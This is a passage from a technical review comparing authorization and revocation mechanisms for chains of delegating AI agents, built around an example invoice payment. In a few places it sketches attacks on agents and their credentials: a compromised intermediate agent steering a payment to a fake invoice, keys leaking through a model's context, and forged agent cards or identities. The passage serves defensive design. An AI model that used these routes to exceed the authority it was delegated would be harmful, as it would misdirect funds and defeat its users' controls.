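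Khan and Syed set out five security properties, including that E(t) never exceeds D. Most follow directly from the formula, because an intersection cannot add permissions. The properties depend on accurate security reports and a gateway that agents cannot bypass.

Nobody appears to have tested the proposal. Khan and Syed work through example decisions, which they say are not measurements, and report no attack success rates or delays. They leave experiments to future work and acknowledge that only a direct comparison could show an advantage over a well-configured existing system.

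The main drawback is probably reduced availability. If a required report is missing or out of date, P refuses the action, so a fault in the monitoring could block a legitimate payment. Reports about B would probably have to come from B's own company, which may be slow to tell a customer that B has been compromised.

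## The mechanisms compared on delegation chains, scope and revocation

Ana's company could consider eight mechanisms for the payment to Birch. Their default behaviour differs as follows:

| Mechanism | Who can narrow a grant | Can P check every hop offline? | Does the token identify each delegator? | What a restriction can express | What Ana's company can revoke singly | What a thief can do with the token |
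|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE | Nobody | No hops to check | No | Nothing, identity only | Nothing | JWT form: impersonate C. Other forms: nothing without the key |
| OAuth token exchange | The server | No | Optionally, on the server's word | Scopes or agreed JSON fields | Any token the server tracks | Use all its authority, if it is a bearer token |
| AIMS | The server | No | As for token exchange | As for token exchange | As for token exchange, with optional signals | As for token exchange |
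| Macaroons | Any holder | Only with the root key | No | Any condition P can evaluate | The whole family, or a branch that someone labelled | Use all its authority |
| Biscuit | Any holder | Yes | No | Datalog checks | Any grant and those below it | Use all its authority |
| AIP, chained | Any holder | Yes | By name, without proof | Tools, expiry, a budget ceiling | Keys, or blocks through Biscuit's identifiers | Use all its authority |
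| UCAN | The named receiver | Yes | By key | Commands and comparisons on arguments | Any grant and those below it | Nothing without the key |
| AATs | The holder of the bound key | Yes | By key | Tools and typed limits on arguments | Nothing by standard, though P can list token IDs | Nothing without the key |

### Recording a chain, proving it and proving that it narrowed

A log entry listing Ana, O, B and C helps after something goes wrong, but it is only as reliable as whoever wrote it. OAuth's nested `act` claims are this kind of record, because P has S's signature on the list but no evidence from O or B. Many organisations lack even a record. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments.

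To prove the chain, P needs evidence from each delegator. With Biscuit, P can prove the order of the three grants and that nobody has altered them, but not who wrote the second. With UCAN and AATs, P can prove that the holder of B's key signed C's grant, but it still has to find out which company holds that key.

A signature is also weak evidence of what a person wanted. *Authorization Architectures* distinguishes proof that a key-holder signed something from proof that a human intended the result, and calls the second an open problem. If Ana signs a grant to pay Birch's invoices, and O and B then choose invoice 118, her signature doesn't show that she wanted that invoice paid.

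With macaroons, Biscuit and UCAN, P tests every limit, so it doesn't need proof that each grant narrowed the one before it. With AATs, P must compare neighbouring tokens to confirm the narrowing, and with OAuth it must trust S to have enforced it. Testing every limit seems safest between companies that run different software, since their systems may compare tokens by different rules.

Narrowing a grant limits how much an agent can do, but Niyikiza points out that a compromised agent in the middle of a chain can narrow it in a way that serves the attacker. For example, a compromised B could restrict C to invoice 119, a fake €480 invoice in Birch's name. Every signature would be valid and every limit would be tighter than the one before, so P would pay unless it detected the fake using its own records.

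The chain also covers nothing before its first signer. *InterSAGE* also applies narrowing to the supply chain behind an agent, and reports that this catches an operator who widens an agent's capabilities, which AIP's single-issuer model does not.

### Expressing a limit, enforcing it and choosing it

Biscuit and UCAN can make the amount limit depend on the payee within one grant. Macaroons and OAuth tokens can too, if P's software supports the condition. AATs need a separate token for each limit, and AIP's standard rules can't make the limit depend on the payee. No format can enforce a shared total unless P keeps count.

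A limit that a token expresses correctly can still be lost before it reaches the component that acts. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* gives the example of a user who lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The system records this policy correctly, then issues a credential that grants a general permission to send mail. The mail service checks the credential correctly, but would still deliver the summary if the agent addressed it to Bob.

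The same could happen after P accepts C's token. If P passed its bank gateway a token containing only `invoices:pay`, the gateway could not detect a change from €420 to €4,200. Let G be the set of actions that Ana approved, and I the set that the whole system allows once every component has translated her limits. The limits survive only if

I ⊆ G

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, suggests connecting older services through a gateway, which would check a detailed agent token and exchange it for the plain API key that the old service expects. This avoids rewriting the service, but the API key doesn't carry the €420 limit. The gateway therefore has to enforce the limit itself, and no agent may get hold of the key.

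A service should refuse a limit that it doesn't understand, so companies also have to agree on a vocabulary for limits. *Authorization Architectures* finds no widely adopted vocabulary for detailed limits, so a receiver may be unable to confirm that one limit is narrower than another. Ana's payment is a fairly easy case because her company runs P and can publish the meanings of `payee` and `amount` for O and B to use.

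Somebody must also choose the right limits, and that depends on how the agent plans to do the work. B could read invoice 118 on its own machine, or it could upload all of Birch's invoices to an outside analysis service. Giving B exactly the permissions needed for the second plan would still disclose far more than the task requires. *Rethinking Access Control* therefore proposes that an agent first look for a plan π whose required permissions R(π) fit within its current grant:

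R(π) ⊆ A(B)

The agent should ask for more authority only if it finds no adequate plan. Plans can be hard to compare because one may need sensitive local files while another discloses less sensitive data to an outsider.

Asking Ana about every action would not work for long. South expects one person to have dozens of agents that make thousands of decisions a day, and warns that people will start approving requests by reflex. South suggests, among other things, having an AI system turn a plain-language instruction into precise permissions that the user's system then enforces. El Helou and colleagues' results suggest that this translation can easily go wrong when a task needs several tools.

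South also describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which uses two signed statements, an intent mandate that records the general instruction and a cart mandate that records approval of a particular purchase. Ana could sign "pay Birch's invoices" first and "€420 for invoice 118" later. If she has authorized payments in advance, the agent can produce the cart mandate itself for any purchase that meets her conditions exactly. She then doesn't have to approve forty invoices one by one, but her safety depends on how well she wrote the conditions.

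### How long C can keep paying

Suppose Ana withdraws B's authority at time w, C's token expires at time e, and P learns of the withdrawal after a delay d. C can keep paying for at most

min(e − w, d)

Here e − w is the 40 minutes from 15:30 to 16:10, so the result depends on how P learns of the withdrawal:

| P's method | Notification delay | C's last possible payment |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry alone | P never learns of it | 16:10 |
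| List polled every five minutes | Up to five minutes | 15:35 |
| Signal from Ana's company | Usually seconds | Seconds after 15:30 |
| Live check at every request | None | None from the next request |

The polling figure assumes that Ana's withdrawal reaches the list at once and that P uses each new copy immediately. More generally, if publishing takes time p, polling happens every r minutes and P's servers cache their decisions for time c, then

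d ≤ p + r + c

With one minute for publishing, five for polling and two for caching, C could pay until 15:38. According to the documentation for Ory's identity software, servers that share one cache stop accepting an API key as soon as an administrator revokes it. If each server has its own cache, only the server that processed the revocation stops immediately, and the others stop only when their cached results expire.

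B is a bigger risk than C because it can pay or start new payers until 17:00, so e − w is 90 minutes. To estimate the exposure from a whole branch, Ana's company therefore has to use the expiry time of the grant it withdrew, not that of C's token.

Exposure depends on how many times an agent can use a credential as well as how long it lasts. South proposes limiting the number of uses to bound the harm done before a late revocation. C can take at most €420, because P won't pay invoice 118 twice. With expiry alone, B could pay any number of Birch's outstanding invoices in 90 minutes, at up to €500 each. A limit of three payments would cap the loss at €1,500, and a limit on the running total would cap it at €500. P would have to keep a count to enforce either limit.

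None of these methods recalls a payment that P has already sent. *Rethinking Access Control* notes that revoking an agent's credential does not cancel a request that another service is processing. If P instructed the bank at 15:29, Ana's company would have to ask the bank to stop the transfer.

### What each choice costs when the network fails

Suppose P loses contact with the source of revocation information just before 15:30. P's rule for that situation matters more than its usual method:

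| P's rule | C's last possible payment | Effect on legitimate payments |
|---|---|---|
| Check expiry alone | 16:10 | None |
| Keep using the old list | 16:10 | None |
| Refuse once the list is 15 minutes old | Just before 15:45 | All stop after 15 minutes |
| Live check, allow if there is no answer | 16:10 | None |
| Live check, refuse if there is no answer | None after 15:30 | All stop at once |

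During an outage, a live check that allows payments is no better than expiry alone. An attacker who can block P's connection can also cause an outage, which keeps a withdrawn grant usable under the permissive rules or stops every payment under the strict ones. Setting a maximum age F for the list limits both problems. The bound on d is then p + F + c instead of p + r + c, however long the outage lasts.

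Fly.io's servers can work through a short loss of contact because they cache verified macaroons, but not a long one, because they then empty their caches and must verify every token online. *Operationalizing Macaroons* criticizes this because it can require a connection across an ocean, for example from Singapore to Australia. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Fly.io — Operationalizing Macaroons* (2025), the company accepted this because it did not want to copy its revocation database to 35 regions.

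P can use different rules for different actions. *Authorization Architectures* suggests accepting a narrow token and keeping a log for low-risk reads, adding a check at the service for medium-risk actions, and asking the owner again for high-risk ones, including payments. Asking Ana again would be sensible for an unusual payment, but for routine invoices within limits she has already set, it would remove much of the benefit of delegating. Having P check the list live and refuse if it gets no answer seems a reasonable compromise for Ana, since her company runs both.

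### Central control or offline narrowing

South's white paper presents a choice between two architectures. In a centrally managed system, agents use OAuth token exchange. The authorization server applies one policy to every delegation and can revoke authority fairly easily, but each delegation has to wait for the server. In a more decentralised network, agents narrow their own macaroons or Biscuit tokens offline. This suits agents that delegate often and unpredictably, but South considers offline revocation and compatibility with existing web standards unfinished.

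South considers existing OAuth systems adequate when agents act promptly for a user inside one trust domain, but expects trouble when agents work across companies, run for a long time or start agents of their own. Ana's task falls into the second group. South also calls revocation "largely unsolved" because there is no clear way to pass a withdrawal down a chain of offline tokens.

Revocation is easier than that last point suggests, because the withdrawal only has to reach P, not B or C. Once B's grant is on P's list, P can refuse C's whole chain, unless the token is an unlabelled macaroon. Revocation gets harder as more services accept the token, but only one service accepts Ana's.

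South's choice also combines the separate decisions of whether B must contact a server to narrow its grant and whether P must contact one before it pays. B can narrow its grant offline while P checks revocation live. Asor comes close to this view, describing offline verification and an online delegation server as "halves of one design". The online half is the server in Sweeney's draft on the IETF site. Even if a company added that server, services would still check signatures and limits themselves.

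### SPIFFE identities with attenuated tokens

*Authorization Architectures* rates ten families of mechanisms on how fully they meet a set of requirements within their own scope. Four of its ratings show why a combination is attractive:

| | Attribution | Explicit delegation | Narrowing | Time limits and revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE and WIMSE | Substantial | None | None | Substantial |
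| OAuth | Partial | Substantial | None | Substantial |
| AIP | Substantial | Substantial | Substantial | Substantial |
| Capabilities | None | Substantial | Complete | None |

SPIFFE and capabilities each cover what the other lacks. The rating of "none" for attribution is arguably too low for UCAN, in which every delegator signs, and "substantial" is arguably too high for AIP, whose default tokens don't prove who wrote each block. According to the review, the evidence for AIP comes only from a prototype, whereas companies have used SPIFFE and OAuth in production.

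In a combined design, SPIFFE would supply the keys and AATs would carry the authority. Suppose the two companies have federated, and O, B and C each have an SVID with a key that no other agent shares. The payment could then run like this:

1. At 15:00, O logs in to S with its SVID, and Ana approves its request. S issues a token for payments of up to €5,000, binds it to the public key in O's SVID and adds Ana's name as an extra claim.
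2. At 15:05, O connects to B and checks its SVID. O copies B's public key into a narrower token for Birch, €500 and 17:00, then signs it. It reports the new token's ID to Ana's company.
3. At 15:10, B starts C, and SPIRE gives C an SVID. B checks it and signs a token, bound to C's key, for invoice 118, €420 and 16:10.
4. At 15:20, C connects to P with its SVID. It sends all three tokens and a signed proof that covers the tool and its arguments.
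5. P checks the SVID with the `books.example` bundle, the chain with S's public key, and the proof with the key in C's token. It confirms that the SVID contains that same key.
6. P tests the request against all three tokens and looks for their IDs on the revocation list. It also checks the running total and confirms that nobody has paid the invoice. Then it pays Birch.
7. At 15:30, Ana withdraws B's authority, and her company puts the ID of B's token on the list. P refuses the next request from B or any of its payers. O can carry on, and B's SVID remains valid for other work.

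P could authorize the payment with the token alone. The SVID adds evidence of which company runs C, and it lets O and B confirm that they are delegating to the right keys. O and B can delegate while S is down. Only the revocation check needs a live connection, which stays inside Ana's company.

Niyikiza describes AATs and workload identity as complementary but doesn't fully specify how to join them. An appendix to the draft suggests that the `iss` field of an agent's root token may refer to the agent's workload identity, but elsewhere the draft requires that field to identify the issuer, which here is S. Two companies would have to agree on a different field for the SPIFFE ID. They would also have to agree on how to send the chain, because the draft leaves that to each deployment.

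*Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026) combines SPIFFE with OAuth. Each agent receives an SVID for its session and, through token exchange, a short-lived token for one class of action. The design also ties the token to a measurement of the protected hardware area where the agent runs, so a compromised host cannot reuse it. Unlike ordinary SPIRE attestation, this protects against the machine's operator. However, agents need special hardware, and every new token requires a call to the server.

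### Identity-verified capability tokens

*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, Accenture Labs, September 2026) proposes a similar combination without SPIFFE. It uses decentralized identifiers (DIDs) and a chain of signed JWTs.

| | SPIFFE with AATs | Subramanian and Sengupta |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's name | SPIFFE ID | DID |
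| Evidence for the name | The agent's company attests the program | Control of a web domain, or a public directory |
| First signature | S, after Ana approves | Ana, with a key that P has registered |
| Check that a grant is narrower | Fixed rules for each type of limit | Rules that depend on the field of use |
| Proof of possession | Required | Optional for the service |
| Preferred revocation | Live check at P | Online validation service |

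In one example, a user plans a trip to Paris with a budget of $5,000. A coordinating agent gives a flight agent a token to reserve seats for up to $1,500, and gives other agents tokens to reserve hotels and restaurants. None of these tokens lets an agent spend money. Once the user has approved the whole plan, the coordinator revokes them and issues new ones that allow exact payments. Ana could use the same two stages, letting B prepare a list of payments before anyone receives authority to make them. This would probably catch more mistakes than a €500 limit, since she would see the payees and amounts.

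Subramanian and Sengupta, like Karp, keep credentials away from the language model, in a separate program that they call a wallet. They write that this can make theft of private keys through the model's context "impossible by construction", but that claim covers only the keys. The remaining risks they list include signed proofs that pass through the model, challenges that the model obtains from a service, and changes to the wallet's policy through a manipulated screen. They recommend sending proofs directly from the wallet to the service and requiring a second device for policy changes.

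The wallet also offers better privacy than SPIFFE. It can prove selected facts about a user and give each service a different identifier, so a hotel and an airline can't easily link their records. In the SPIFFE design, P receives the entire chain, and anyone who logs it can see the companies and limits involved.

On revocation, Subramanian and Sengupta think most users should accept the delay of an online check. They also consider three alternatives:

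- Tokens could last five minutes, with a check at each renewal, as under OAuth.
- The service could check every parent token. For Ana's chain, three checks of 50 milliseconds in sequence would take 150 milliseconds.
- The service could use a cryptographic accumulator, a published value that lets it test whether a token is still valid. This avoids a separate query for each token, but P still needs a recent value, so d depends on how often it fetches one.

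The paper reports no attack tests or timings. Its main technical gap is in the narrowing rule, which requires services to reject a grant that exceeds its parent but leaves them to decide how to compare the two.

### New failure points

Combining identity with capabilities introduces faults that neither has alone. For example, renewing a certificate can cause P to refuse a legitimate payment. If SPIRE issued C's one-hour certificate at 15:10, it would replace the certificate at about 15:40, and a replacement with a new key would no longer match C's token. C could keep using the old certificate until 16:10, but B's token lasts until 17:00, longer than any one-hour certificate issued before 16:00.

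The companies could fix this by putting the SPIFFE ID in each token as well as the key. B would then authenticate with its current SVID and sign the proof with the older key. This works only if B's software keeps that key after the certificate expires, and B's company would have to protect it for longer than SPIFFE keys are meant to last.

An attacker who controls the SPIRE server at B's company can now obtain authority as well as a name. They could issue themselves an SVID in B's name and wait for O to delegate, and O would then copy the attacker's key into a valid €500 token.

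An agent may have different names in different protocols. Prakash notes that an SVID used for an MCP call has no defined connection to the agent card, the description that an agent publishes for A2A. If O found B through its card, O would need other evidence to know which SPIFFE ID was B's. An attacker could publish a convincing card with their own SPIFFE ID, and every later signature check would succeed for the wrong agent.

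More services also have to work at the same time. If SPIRE, the bundle and the revocation list were each available 99.9% of the time and failed independently, all three would be available together about 99.7% of the time. Expected downtime would rise from about 9 hours a year for one service to about 26 for all three. Caching would reduce the downtime, but a missed bundle update could still make P refuse C even though Ana's grant was valid.

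Because an agent's identity and its grant are revoked separately, it can also lose one and keep the other. Ana's withdrawal ends B's grant but not its identity. If B's company deletes C's registration entry, C's SVID expires within an hour, but C's token doesn't change, so the deletion stops C only if P requires a current SVID. South warns that a compromised agent may keep its registration and trust relationships after a company has revoked its access, and recommends deleting the identity and notifying every federated domain.

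Finally, the evidence may be gone before a dispute is settled. To recheck C's identity a year later, an investigator would need C's certificate and the `books.example` keys from the day of the payment. B's company will have removed those keys from its bundle by then, so P has to archive them with the token chain.
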